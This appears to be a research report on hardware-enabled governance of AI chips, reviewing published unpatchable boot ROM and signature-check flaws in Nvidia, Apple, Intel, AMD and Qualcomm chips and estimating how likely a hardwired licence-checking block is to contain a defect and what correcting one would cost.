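When a phone or games console starts, its processor first runs a short program called the boot ROM. This program checks the maker's signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Makers put the first program in mask ROM because all the later checks depend on it. Like a hardwired licence check, the boot ROM runs at every start and should refuse anything without a valid signature.

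In April 2018 Kate Temkin, a member of a group that studied the Nintendo Switch console, disclosed an error in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra chips. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reports that the code did not properly limit how much data it copied, so the data could overwrite other parts of memory. NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, the official US record, places the error in the chips' recovery mode and dates the faulty processors to before 2016. The Switch used one of these, the Tegra X1. According to Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018), 14.8 million consoles had already shipped, and neither Nvidia nor Nintendo could fix them.

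The Tegra boot ROM accepted small patches, but only in the factory. This may be how Nintendo later sold the corrected consoles described in HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks*. Cisco, which used the same chip in some of its products, released a software update that permanently disabled a function, apparently the recovery mode (Cisco, 2018). That removes the danger in products that don't need recovery mode, but only if the owner installs the update.

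Apple's error affected more products. It was in seven generations of chips, from the A5 to the A11, which Apple used in iPhones from the 4S to the X and in some iPads, watches and other devices. It became public in September 2019. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, at a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, describe it as a "use-after-free", meaning that a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up. They concluded that only replacing the device would guarantee protection.

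The A12, which had been on sale for a year, did not have this error. Apple may have found the error itself, or removed it by chance when revising the code. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) pointed out that Apple was still selling the iPhone 8, which had the error, and urged journalists, activists and politicians to move to a phone with an A12 or later.

The A12 also had an error. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reports that the research firm Paradigm Shift published it in June 2026, after informing Apple. This time the fault appears to be in a circuit, the USB controller, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as a Synopsys design. The controller can lose track of where in memory it should write. The A12 and A13 lack two precautions found in other Apple chips. In the A11, Apple's software resets the controller's position after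 every packet of data, which avoids the problem. In the A14 and later chips, the boot ROM sets up memory protection correctly.

When a chip designer buys a block that other companies already use, those companies may find its errors first, but this error remained unpublished for years. Whether it did harm depended on Apple's own code. Apple could have proved that code correct against a specification of the controller's intended behavior, and the chip would still have been insecure.

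Anyone who replaced an iPhone X with an iPhone 11 to avoid the first error got a phone with the second. Together, the two errors affect nine consecutive generations. TechSpot reports that Apple will support the iPhone 11 with software updates for at least another year, so the phone isn't obsolete.

Intel computers have a management engine, a small separate processor that handles security functions. SecurityWeek reports that Intel learned of an error in the engine from a partner and issued an advisory in May 2019. The security company Positive Technologies later found the error independently and announced in 2020 that it was in the boot ROM of most Intel chipsets from the previous five years. According to TechCentral.ie's *Intel CSME flaw is unpatchable, researchers warn*, the faulty code loads the engine's firmware. Intel can update the firmware but not the code that loads it. Of the chipsets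 then available, only the tenth generation was free of the error.

In IT Pro's *Intel ‘unable to fix’ critical hardware-encoded CPU flaw*, Intel said it had released mitigations. Positive Technologies maintained that no firmware update could fix the error, and advised users to turn off disk encryption that relied on the engine or consider moving to Intel's tenth-generation processors. Both positions can be correct, because an update can block some routes to an error without removing it. Positive Technologies also warned that people could use the flaw on their own computers to get around copy protection, which, like a licence check, restricts the machine's owner.

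The most recent case besides Apple's involves Qualcomm chips. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *KLCERT-25-012* (2026) lists all versions of seven chip series as affected and classifies the error as a "write-what-where condition", in which an attacker can control what the chip writes to memory and where. Kaspersky's *Qualcomm vulnerability* (2026) lists budget smartphones, industrial equipment and car control units among the products that use these chips. Kaspersky reported the error to Qualcomm in March 2025, and Qualcomm acknowledged it a month later (Kaspersky, 2026). The technical details came out in April 2026, so for 13 months the two companies knew about a permanent flaw that most owners could not have learned about. Qualcomm promised to fix the error in future chips.

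Intel offered every owner a new chip in 1994, but none of these companies did. They were under less pressure, because the errors did not spoil anyone's calculations. All of the flaws require physical access to the device, which the makers treated as reassuring. In its *Security Notice* (2018), for example, NVIDIA stressed that nobody could use the Tegra flaw over the internet. This is a good reason for phone owners to worry less, but it doesn't help a regulator of AI chips, because the chips' owners have physical access to them all the time.

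### The signature check was often not the part that failed

The published errors in the Tegra, Apple and Qualcomm cases were in the handling of memory, mostly in code that receives outside data during start-up or repair, and not in the mathematics of the signature check. Proving that the check accepted only genuine signatures would not have revealed these errors, because an attacker could take control of the chip's program before the check was complete.

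A licence check also has to receive licences from outside, so it could fail in the same way. Designers can reduce the risk by building it from logic gates alone, with fixed-length inputs and no stored program, which would rule out bugs such as a use-after-free. If the check instead runs a program from mask ROM on a small processor, as security modules often do, it can contain all the same mistakes as these boot ROMs. Apple's USB controller shows that pure circuits can also mishandle memory if they can write to it.

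### Two AMD errors that updates could correct

AMD's processors should load a microcode patch only if AMD has signed it. In 2025 AMD disclosed "improper signature verification" in the part of the processor's ROM that loads patches, which let someone with administrator rights load microcode that AMD had not approved. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) credits five Google researchers with the discovery and lists every generation from Zen 1, launched in 2017, to Zen 5 as affected. AMD's first bulletin did not include Zen 5, but according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*, AMD added it a month later. A regulator could likewise have trouble establishing at first which chips contained a defect.

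This case is the closest here to a failed licence check, because a hardwired check accepted things it should have refused. AMD could still correct it in processors already sold, because updatable code also runs during start-up. The complete fix comes in an update to the BIOS, the motherboard's firmware. According to Ubuntu, updating the operating system alone is not enough.

An owner who wanted to load unapproved microcode could keep the old BIOS. AMD faced a version of this problem because some customers run confidential programs on someone else's computers. For these customers, the processor can issue a report showing that the fix is active, although some computers need a further firmware update first. A regulator could require a similar report before granting a licence, but the functions that produce the report would also have to be free of defects.

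The second AMD error is in RDSEED, an instruction that supplies random numbers from a physical source. If the processor has no random number ready, it should report failure so the program can try again. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7055, October 2025* (2025) says that Zen 5 processors can return 0 far too often while reporting success. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-44990 · Amd · Ryzen 9000 +5* (2025) attributes the discovery to an engineer at Meta and says that the error occurs in the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction under heavy memory load.

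A random number generator that wrongly returns 0 is a serious problem for any licence scheme that relies on random nonces to stop an owner from reusing an old licence. Suppose a chip made each 64-bit nonce from two 32-bit random numbers, and one in ten of those numbers was wrongly 0. If the failures were independent, the nonce would be all zeros about once in every 100 attempts, instead of once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹. An owner with an old licence for the all-zero nonce could reuse it each time that nonce came up. If heavy use made the failures more common, as it does in Zen 5, the owner could also make this happen more often.

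AMD offered three ways to avoid the problem until an update arrived. Software could use the 64-bit form of RDSEED, which does not have the error, or treat every 0 as a failure and try again. The computer's owner could also hide the instruction from software. A hardwired licence check would need such a precaution in the circuit from the start. Combining the random bits with a stored counter would also keep the nonces from repeating, although they would become predictable if the random source failed completely.

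A proof might have caught this error. AMD describes it as improper handling of insufficient entropy (randomness), which suggests the fault is in the digital logic around the random source, not the source itself. Engineers can prove that such logic never reports success without fresh bits, if they think to specify that property.

AMD rated the error as high severity and sent corrections to computer makers. TechSpot reported that AMD expected to finish by January 2026. *CVE-2025-62626*, an undated entry in the security tracker for Debian, a widely used form of Linux, lists the AMD microcode packages as vulnerable in every version it covers. Many computers that run Debian may have received the correction through the BIOS instead. An update has to pass from AMD to a computer maker and then to the owner, and it can stall at any step.

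### Mechanisms that held up

Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in 2013, and TechSpot describes an attack shown in 2026 as the first public, reproducible breach of its hardware defences. The boot ROM had therefore withstood more than 12 years of attempts by people who could open up their own consoles. The attack disturbs the chip's power supply so that the processor skips or misreads instructions, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that it did not depend on a software error. It does not work on the later One S and One X.

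A successful attack that makes a correct circuit misbehave doesn't prove that the design was defective, because that depends on what the specification required. Particle.news' *Ledger Discloses Unpatchable Boot-ROM Flaw in MediaTek Dimensity 7300* covers such a case from 2025, in which researchers used electromagnetic pulses against a phone chip. MediaTek, the maker, replied that such attacks were out of scope for a consumer chip. They could hardly be out of scope for a governance mechanism, because the chip's owner might have a laboratory and a strong motive to defeat it.

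Apple's phones provide some evidence that separate security blocks limit the damage from hardware errors. The Secure Enclave, a processor separate from the main one, protects the phones' passcodes and encryption keys. Hatleback and colleagues wrote that the error in the A5 to A11 chips did not by itself give an attacker the information the Secure Enclave protected. MacRumors reports that the 2026 error doesn't directly affect the Secure Enclave either, though control of the boot ROM makes the Secure Enclave easier to attack.

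### Published failures are a biased sample

The table shows how long products with each error were on sale before the error became public. Each period starts with the release of the first affected product, or in an approximate year where the sources give only a range. Some makers will have known about the error before it became public.

| Error | On sale from | Public from | Gap | Correctable in sold chips? |
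|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Tegra | Before 2016 | April 2018 | More than 2 years | No, but some products could avoid it |
| Intel management engine | About 2015 | May 2019 | About 4 years | Not fully |
| Apple A5 to A11 | 2011 | September 2019 | About 8 years | No |
| AMD signature check | 2017 | 2025 | About 8 years | Yes |
| AMD RDSEED | 2024 | October 2025 | About 1 year | Yes |
| Qualcomm | About 2014 | April 2026 | About 12 years | No |
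| Apple A12 and A13 | September 2018 | June 2026 | Almost 8 years | No |

These seven failures are little help in estimating how often hardwired mechanisms fail, because nobody has counted the mechanisms that work. The failure rate would be 70% if these were the only failures among ten designs, but 0.7% among 1,000. A boot ROM that works for 15 years gets no news coverage. The Xbox One is an exception, and it became well known only because so many people had tried to break it.

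Journalists and researchers also favour errors that nobody can fix, which makes hardwired functions look worse than updatable ones. Popular products get more scrutiny too. The Switch attracted several groups, and Temkin published early because another group had released an account of a flaw. She described her finding as one of several relevant boot ROM vulnerabilities. A less popular chip with the same errors might never have gained a bad reputation.

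Other biases make the record look better than it is. The table omits errors that nobody has found yet, and four of the seven listed errors took about eight years or more to become public. Apple's A14, introduced in 2020, has no publicly known boot ROM flaw, but neither did the A5 or the A12 at the same age. Someone who profits from a flaw may also keep it secret. Hobbyists who want to run their own software on a console usually publish what they find, but a company using a false permit to run AI chips without a licence would have good reason not to.

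Looking at every generation of one maker's chips avoids some of this bias, because it includes the successes too. Apple's A5 to A13 all had a known boot ROM error, and all five generations of AMD's Zen had a known error in their signature check. These 14 failures came from only three mistakes, because the companies reused the faulty code or circuits. They are therefore better evidence of how far one mistake can spread than of how often engineers make one. Apple and AMD are also in the sample because somebody found errors in their chips, so some of the bias remains.

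Open designs could provide a fairer sample. OpenTitan and Caliptra are small security blocks whose developers publish the source code and a list of reported problems, whether or not anyone outside has found a flaw. The length of such a list would greatly exaggerate the risk, because it includes feature requests, errors in the tests, and mistakes that the developers corrected while still writing the design. The useful figure is the number of errors that required a change to the circuits or the ROM after the developers froze a version for manufacture, compared with the number of frozen versions. Even then, people would have had less time to find errors in a young design than in the A5 or the first Zen.

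## How likely is a hardwired governance mechanism to contain a defect?

Errata lists cover whole processors, and published security failures are a biased sample, so neither shows how likely a particular governance mechanism is to be faulty. A rough estimate is still possible if a design is described in enough detail. The most concrete proposal for a fully hardwired mechanism is the embedded off-switch that Petrie described in 2025.

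### The embedded off-switch

Petrie would build thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, into every AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip cannot work without, such as adding numbers or sending a packet of data left or right. The block performs the operation only while it has a usage allowance:

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
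2. The chip's owner sends the nonce to the regulator, who uses a private key to sign a licence for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature against the public key in its mask ROM. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops until it receives another licence.

Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier licence at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. (The assumptions he lists actually multiply to 3.65 trillion, which makes a match ten times less likely still.)

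The circuit that checks signatures would make up most of each block. Petrie chooses ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, and cites a design for it with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, he estimates fewer than 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

The large number of blocks defends against physical attack. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Such a project might disable one block with laboratory equipment, but it would have to disable thousands on each chip without damaging the circuits they control.

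Petrie says little about mistakes in the blocks themselves. He acknowledges that flaws could block legitimate use, and answers that designers can reduce this risk with "the same techniques that are successfully used" for a chip's other IP blocks. (An IP block is a ready-made circuit design that a company buys or reuses.)

These techniques work well enough for companies to sell the chips, but AMD sells the EPYC 9005 with 45 published errata, plans to fix only three, and relies on updatable software to avoid several of the worst. Ordinary blocks therefore succeed partly because companies can correct for their defects after sale, which is impossible for a hardwired block. Petrie's answer also covers only false denials. Engineers are likely to notice those in the laboratory but could easily miss a false permit.

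Small circuits can have defects too. According to *Intel's $475 million error*, the Pentium's division table had roughly 4,900 transistor sites, about an eighth of the number of transistors in one security block. The table had a short mathematical specification, and Intel still got 16 of its cells wrong. However, one famous failure isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and a modern proof would probably have caught that mistake.

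### Four possible outcomes

A block can differ from what the regulator needed in several ways, and the consequences are very different.

| Outcome | Example in a security block | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless defect | One bit of the nonce is always 0, leaving 127 random bits | Nobody |
| False permit | The allowance wraps around from zero to its maximum | The regulator |
| False denial | One digit of the stored public key is wrong | The owner |
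| Correct circuit, wrong rule | The block counts packets, but the law limits calculations | Either |

The problem in the last row could easily occur with Petrie's design. His simplest example of a controlled operation is routing packets, so the allowance in such a block would be counted in packets. If the law limited total computation, an owner could exceed the limit while staying within the allowance by doing more computation per packet.

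A rule can also be wrong for unusual circumstances. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, so that chips keep running if the network fails. But each block's allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts. A data centre that lost power and its network connection could not run its chips again until licences arrived some other way, such as by satellite or on a storage device. The regulator might want this, but every block would enforce it even if the regulator did not.

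A more flexible mechanism could avoid this problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a separate processor that monitors an AI chip and checks its use against specified rules. If the rules are in updatable software, the regulator can replace a wrong one.

The estimate that follows covers only errors in the circuit, so the chance of a wrong rule comes on top.

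### An estimate from lines of code

The expected number of defects in a finished block is

lines of RTL × errors per line × share of errors that escape

Suppose a block has 5,000 lines, engineers make eight errors per thousand lines, and 1% of the errors escape. Then the expected number of defects is

5,000 × 0.008 × 0.01 = 0.4

This is an average over many such blocks, most of which would have no defects. If every line has the same small chance of containing one, independently of the others, the chance that a block has at least one is

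1 − e^(−0.4) = 0.33

or 33%. If only 0.1% of errors escape, the expected number falls to 0.04 and the chance to about 4%.

Intel's figures can replace some of these assumptions. Sarangi and colleagues counted 109 published errata for the Pentium 4. That is about 1.4% of the number of errors Intel found before tape-out, or 0.11 errata per thousand lines of RTL.

Three errors reached the first silicon in the Core i7's execution cluster, which Intel checked mainly by formal verification. Kaivola and colleagues write that a cluster usually has a few hundred thousand lines of RTL. If this one had 300,000, the error rate was 0.01 per thousand lines, about a tenth of the Pentium 4's. The two rates measure different things, because Intel fixed those three errors before selling the chip, and the paper does not cover errors that customers found later.

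The size of a security block is harder to establish, since Petrie gives it in transistors, not lines of code. Dessouky and colleagues put the average RTL module at several hundred lines. A block would need modules for the random numbers, the allowance and overall control, plus several for the signature arithmetic, so ten modules and 5,000 lines is a reasonable upper estimate. The Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors, or about 40 for each line of RTL, and at that ratio a block of 40,000 transistors would take 1,000 lines. This lower estimate is probably too low, because much of a processor is cache memory, which needs few lines of code per transistor.

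The table shows the chance of at least one defect for each combination.

| Defects per thousand lines | 1,000 lines | 5,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (published errata, Pentium 4) | 10% | 42% |
| 0.01 (errors in first silicon, Core i7 execution cluster) | 1% | 5% |

The range is 1% to 42%. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 7%, but there is no strong reason to think the true value is near it.

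Not all of these defects would matter. Hicks and colleagues judged 9% of AMD's errata to be security-critical. If the same share applied here, the chance of a serious defect would be between 0.1% and 5%. The share is probably higher for a security block, because nearly all of it exists to grant or refuse permissions, while most of a processor has nothing to do with them.

The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly, but they often cluster, because one misunderstanding can affect several lines. For the same expected number of defects, clustering lowers the chance of having at least one. If defects always came in pairs, the expected 0.4 defects would amount to 0.2 pairs, and the chance of at least one defect would be 18% instead of 33%.

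There is a good argument that a security block would do better than either Intel design. The Core i7 cluster took about 20 person-years to verify. If a company spent 10 person-years verifying a block of 5,000 lines, it would spend about 30 times as much effort per line as Intel did on that cluster. The cost would be tiny compared with the budget of an AI chip.

This effort would help more with some errors than others. One of the three Core i7 errors that reached silicon was in logic that the team had not yet proved correct but could have with more time. Another was in how the processor stored certain floating-point data, and made it wrongly signal an event for negative infinity. The proof missed this error because the specification treated the condition for the signal as a "don't-care", so more proofs against the same specification would have missed it too.

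### The record of similar blocks

Something close to that last mistake has occurred in a hardware signature checker. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, and a checker should first confirm that both are between 1 and *n* − 1, where *n* is a constant of the scheme. Espressif makes small networked chips, and its *All Errata Descriptions* lists an erratum in which the checker accepts a signature for any message and any public key if *r* and *s* are each 0 or *n*. In a licence check, this would be a complete false permit, because an owner could unlock the chip by sending zeros.

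Espressif does not explain the cause, but a circuit that leaves out the range check can easily behave this way. ECDSA verification divides by *s*, which many circuits do by raising *s* to a large power. This gives 0 when *s* is 0. The calculation can then end in a result that the circuit also represents as 0, which matches *r*. Every multiplication is correct, so a proof of the arithmetic alone would succeed.

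Espressif's *Revision History* (2025) describes a second erratum, in the company's ESP32-C5 chip. Software can turn off the power to a memory that the signature-checking circuit uses, and the circuit then reports every signature as valid. The signature logic could be entirely correct in normal operation, and the error is in how it interacts with power control. Espressif plans to correct this in the next revision of the chip, but has scheduled no fix for the error with zeros.

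In other cases, the error would cause a false denial. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator*, built a circuit on an FPGA that produces ML-DSA signatures, a newer kind meant to resist quantum computers. To sign a message, the circuit generates candidates until one meets certain size limits. Each candidate includes lists of 256 numbers, and because of a timing error, the last one or two in each list arrived after the circuit had accepted or rejected the candidate.

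The circuit passed all the standard tests for its signature scheme. These tests use fixed messages, none of which produced a candidate whose only oversized number was at the end of a list. Random testing eventually found a message for which the circuit accepted the fifth candidate when it should have continued to the eighth, making the signature invalid. If a regulator signed licences with such a circuit, chips would refuse some of them. Park and colleagues could load a corrected design into their FPGA, but they could not have done this with a fixed circuit.

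Open designs offer some support for Petrie's side. lowRISC's *Security IP* presents reusable blocks for encryption and related functions. All but one have been verified as part of an OpenTitan chip and are now in commercial devices. A company that bought one of those blocks would benefit from other people's testing. However, Rizzo and Oberg report in *Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust* that an extra security analysis led to improvements in some OpenTitan blocks, and that conventional verification can miss security problems. Their article promotes the tool they used, and the improvements may not have corrected defects.

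Caliptra, an open security block for data-centre chips, has also needed corrections. A roadmap from CHIPS Alliance (2025), which hosts the project, includes "1.0 bug fixes" in a later release. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*, the RTL and the ROM both have three-digit version numbers, and the last digit goes up with each release of bug fixes. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* has reached version 2.0.3, which suggests three rounds of fixes to version 2.0. The number does not show how many of these changed the circuits, or whether anyone had already manufactured chips with the earlier versions.

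The errata show that false permits can occur in real signature circuits. The evidence still can't narrow the estimate, because nobody has counted the signature checkers that work. Espressif's two errata also concern a block with the same name, so they may not be independent.

### Why thousands of copies do not help

If a chip has 10,000 identical security blocks, a defect in their design is present in every block. Engineers call this a common-mode defect. For example, if the design accepts an invalid signature of zeros, an owner can send that signature to every block and all of them will accept it. The copies still make physical attacks harder, because disabling one block does not disable the others.

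Having many copies of a block also means more false denials across the fleet. In Petrie's nonce calculation, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each and every block receives two licences a day, which makes two billion signature checks a day. If a block wrongly refused one genuine licence in 9 billion, the rate at which the Pentium got random divisions wrong, some chip in the fleet would refuse a valid licence every four or five days. If the error rate were one in a million, there would be 2,000 refusals a day, and a typical chip would have one about every 500 days.

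Whether this matters depends on what the block does after a refusal. If it generates a new nonce, the owner can request another licence, and the delay is short. If the designers left out this step, the block stops when its allowance runs out, and the owner has to restart the chip and obtain new licences for every block.

A false denial that affects every licence is a much bigger problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that frontier companies typically train their largest models on more than 100,000 advanced chips. If those chips shared a faulty block, they would all stop.

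### Several designs on one chip

Petrie proposes putting different kinds of security block on each chip, so that no single weakness unlocks all of them. One variant has no random number generator and makes its nonces from an identity number and a stored count of past licences. Another checks licences with AES, an encryption standard, using a secret key shared with the regulator.

A third variant uses no cryptography. The block contains 10,000 secret bits, the regulator has a copy, and each licence must reveal 50 bits that the block selects at random. After 100 monthly licences, the owner would know at most half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits of the next licence. At one attempt a second, trying all 2²⁵ possibilities would take about a year.

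He also suggests making several physical layouts from the same RTL. This might stop someone from cutting the same wire in every block, but an error in the RTL would still be in all the layouts.

Espressif's errata show how adding a second checker with a different design can help. For both errors in its ECDSA checker, the company tells customers to use a separate checker based on RSA, another signature scheme. If a chip required a signature to pass both checkers, the RSA checker would reject a signature of zeros that the ECDSA checker had accepted.

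The benefit depends on whether separate teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification for launching missile interceptors. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such inputs.

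Most failures still affected only one program, so writing several versions did help, but far less than independence would suggest, because different people tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Petrie's variants differ more than these programs did, because they use different mathematics. For example, a missing range check in ECDSA has no counterpart in AES. But every variant would contain a counter, a reset and a connection to the chip, and would follow the same licensing rule, so they could all share mistakes in those parts.

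Knight and Leveson counted how often programs failed on the same random input, but an owner can attack each design separately because each security block receives its own licence. The owner can send zeros to one design and exploit a different error in another. The designs therefore protect the chip only if at least one has no error that the owner can use to obtain a false permit.

The drawback of this protection is that every block in Petrie's design has to grant permission, because the chip produces faulty results if any part stops. The table uses an illustrative 5% chance of a false permit and 5% chance of a false denial for each design. The third column is calculated as if one percentage point of the false-permit risk came from mistakes common to all designs.

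| Designs on the chip | False permit, independent mistakes | False permit, some common mistakes | False denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 14% |

Adding a third design barely reduces the risk of a false permit if the designs share some mistakes, but it raises the risk of a false denial further. A company that has to sell the chip will worry about false denials, shown in the last column. NVIDIA, which opposes hardware kill switches, points out that its graphics chips are used in CT scanners and air-traffic radar.

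A chip could instead accept a majority decision. If two of three designs were enough, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of either error would be 0.7%. But if one circuit counts the votes for the whole chip, an owner can attack that circuit, and it is the single point of failure that Petrie wanted to avoid. If the chip instead holds a vote at each controlled operation, it needs three blocks at each one, and the voting circuit becomes another design with thousands of identical copies.

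### Accidental and deliberate triggering

Engineers usually measure how rare an error is by the share of ordinary or random inputs that cause it. This works for accidents but not for false permits, because a dishonest owner can choose inputs to try to cause the error, while an honest owner sends only genuine licences and might never encounter it.

Random testing would not find Espressif's error with zeros, because the chance that a random 512-bit signature would trigger it is 4 in 2⁵¹², or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴. But someone who knows ECDSA would try zeros in the first few minutes, because the range check is a well-known step that designers can forget.

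An owner could also work out the failing inputs by analysis. Tim Coe reconstructed the Pentium's division method from a few wrong answers, without access to Intel's design. If the regulator published the RTL for outsiders to inspect, an attacker could run a proof tool on it too. Publication would still be worthwhile if outsiders usually found errors before the company manufactured the chip, since after that only an attacker could use a new discovery.

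Guessing signatures at random is less promising, but more copies of the block make it faster. Suppose a defect made a block accept one random signature in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion), and each attempt took a second. An owner with 1,000 chips and one block on each would need about 35 years on average to find an accepted signature. With 10,000 blocks on each chip working in parallel, it would take about 30 hours. That signature might unlock only one block for one nonce, but it would give the owner an example to study, as Coe had.

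The defect is also permanent. A signature that exploits a missing check would work every time, just as Coe's two numbers always triggered the error on a faulty Pentium. Finding the defect takes laboratory equipment and expertise, but after that anyone can exploit it with a program that sends the right input.

Testing can provide little evidence even about accidental failures. After correcting their error, Park and colleagues tested 301,343 signatures without a failure. If the true failure rate were as high as one in 100,000, a test of that size would still have a 5% chance of finding none. At two billion checks a day, that rate would mean 20,000 failures daily. Such a test would provide almost no reassurance about false permits unless it happened to include the inputs an attacker would choose.

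Attackers can also cause false denials deliberately. Petrie requires that nobody be able to use the blocks to stop legitimate work. A rival or a hostile government might look for an input that makes a block refuse genuine licences, and could find one in the same ways.

### The weakest inputs to the estimate

The rate at which errors escape detection affects the result most. It differs by a factor of about 11 between the two Intel designs, compared with a factor of five for the number of lines. Both rates come from one company's designs, dating from 2000 and 2008. Neither design was a licence check, and no attacker had a strong reason to search them for a way around a restriction.

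Newer tools could lower the rate. *Qihe* (2026) presents a program that analyses RTL without running it. The program found errors in real projects that the developers had not known about and that simpler tools of this type could not detect. Language models can also review RTL. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), the best of five commercial models made 6 wrong judgements in 228 and the worst made 64. The models rarely missed an error, but they often rejected correct code. Engineers could check every false alarm in a block of a few thousand lines, though these tests used known errors in small pieces of code.

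The share of defects that would matter is almost as uncertain as the escape rate. It could be anywhere from the 9% that Hicks and colleagues found in processors to nearly all of them. Determining it would require a collection of defects from real security blocks.

The number of lines could also be wrong because transistor counts do not show how much program code a design needs. The compact ECDSA design that Petrie cites is a small processor. A security block that used such a processor would also need a program in mask ROM, and errors in that program would be as permanent as errors in the circuit.

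The formula leaves out mistakes in connecting the blocks to the rest of the chip, because these do not depend on how many lines a block has. One attack that Petrie lists exploits such a mistake, with an owner finding a way to do useful work on paths that no block controls. He proposes auditing the chip's layout to confirm that several blocks control every path. The audit would have to cover billions of transistors, and the estimate of 1% to 42% assumes that it finds every such mistake.

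## What does it cost to correct a defect in silicon?

The cost of correcting a design defect depends mainly on how many chips the company has made and sold before anyone finds it. If engineers find it before production, the company pays for a respin and waits for the corrected chips. If customers already have the chips, the company may also have to replace them. *Patching Processor Design Errors*, by Narayanasamy, Carneal and Calder, divides the costs in the same way and considers revenue lost through a late launch the most important cost of a defect found before shipment.

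### The parts of a respin's cost

Harry Foster writes in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (September 2025) that a mask set costs "tens of millions of dollars" at 3 nanometres, one of the most advanced manufacturing processes. Siemens' commercial interest could lead it to overstate the price, and factories rarely publish their mask prices. The exact figure hardly matters for a large AI chip because the other costs are much higher.

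Engineers also have to find the cause, design a correction and verify the chip again. Intel needed about 20 person-years to verify one cluster of the Core i7, which would cost $6 million at $300,000 per person-year. Rechecking a whole AI chip would cover more circuits but could reuse most of the existing tests and proofs. The calculations in this section assume $30 million for 100 person-years of engineering and $30 million for masks.

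A wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts many chips, takes weeks or months to process. When engineers find a defect, the factory usually has many unfinished wafers that contain it, and the company may have ordered memory and other parts to go with them. Nvidia's 2025 losses on the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market, show how expensive excess stock can be, although the cause was a US export rule and not a defect. The rule required licences for H20 exports, demand fell, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the rule took effect. A defect might lead to a smaller charge, because the company could still use any parts that it had not yet attached to a faulty chip.

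Delayed sales can cost far more than masks and engineering. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, or about $36 billion a month. Delaying one new chip would cost less than a full month's revenue, because customers could still buy the others. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). At that rate, a one-month delay would postpone about $6.7 billion in sales, more than 100 times the $60 million assumed for masks and engineering.

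Customers would make some of those purchases later, but perhaps not all. Nvidia (2024) aims to complete a new data-centre architecture every year, so a chip that is three months late could lose a quarter of its time as the newest product. Nvidia also warned investors that this pace could cause quality problems and increase warranty costs. Foster writes that a single respin can wipe out an entire product cycle. At Nvidia's pace, that would take a delay of about 12 months, much longer than the delays in the cases below.

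### Why changing only the wiring is cheaper and faster

A metal-only respin saves money because the company can reuse the transistor masks, which are the most expensive. It also saves time if the factory has held back wafers before the wiring stage, because a full respin has to start with blank wafers.

The time saved by using partly finished wafers depends on which layers change and where the factory has held the wafers. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip has 80 layers, the factory finishes one layer a day, and the first 30 layers form the transistors. A full respin on new wafers would take 80 days. If the correction left the transistors unchanged, wafers held after layer 30 would take 50 days. If it changed only the last five layers, wafers held just before those layers would take five days. Making the masks and packaging and testing the chips would add time in each case.

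Whether a licence check could benefit depends on the mistake. If the regulator's public key is wrong and the designers set its digits in a wiring layer, replacing one mask could correct it. A missing check is harder to add. Petrie's security block would have fewer than 9,000 logic gates, so if 1% were spare, engineers would have fewer than 90. A circuit that compared two 256-bit numbers with their limits all at once would need several hundred.

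### The parts of a recall's cost

After sales begin, a company may have to pay for replacement parts and the labour of installing them. Gwennap put the total at $250 for each Pentium. Many owners could lift a Pentium out of its socket, but manufacturers solder other chips to circuit boards, and an AI accelerator shares a package with expensive memory. If technicians can't separate the faulty chip from the board or memory, the company has to replace those too.

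Owners may lose the use of the product while they wait for a replacement, and making replacements takes up factory capacity. Each one costs the maker only its production cost if the factory has capacity to spare, but closer to the selling price if customers are already waiting for chips, because the maker could have sold it to one of them.

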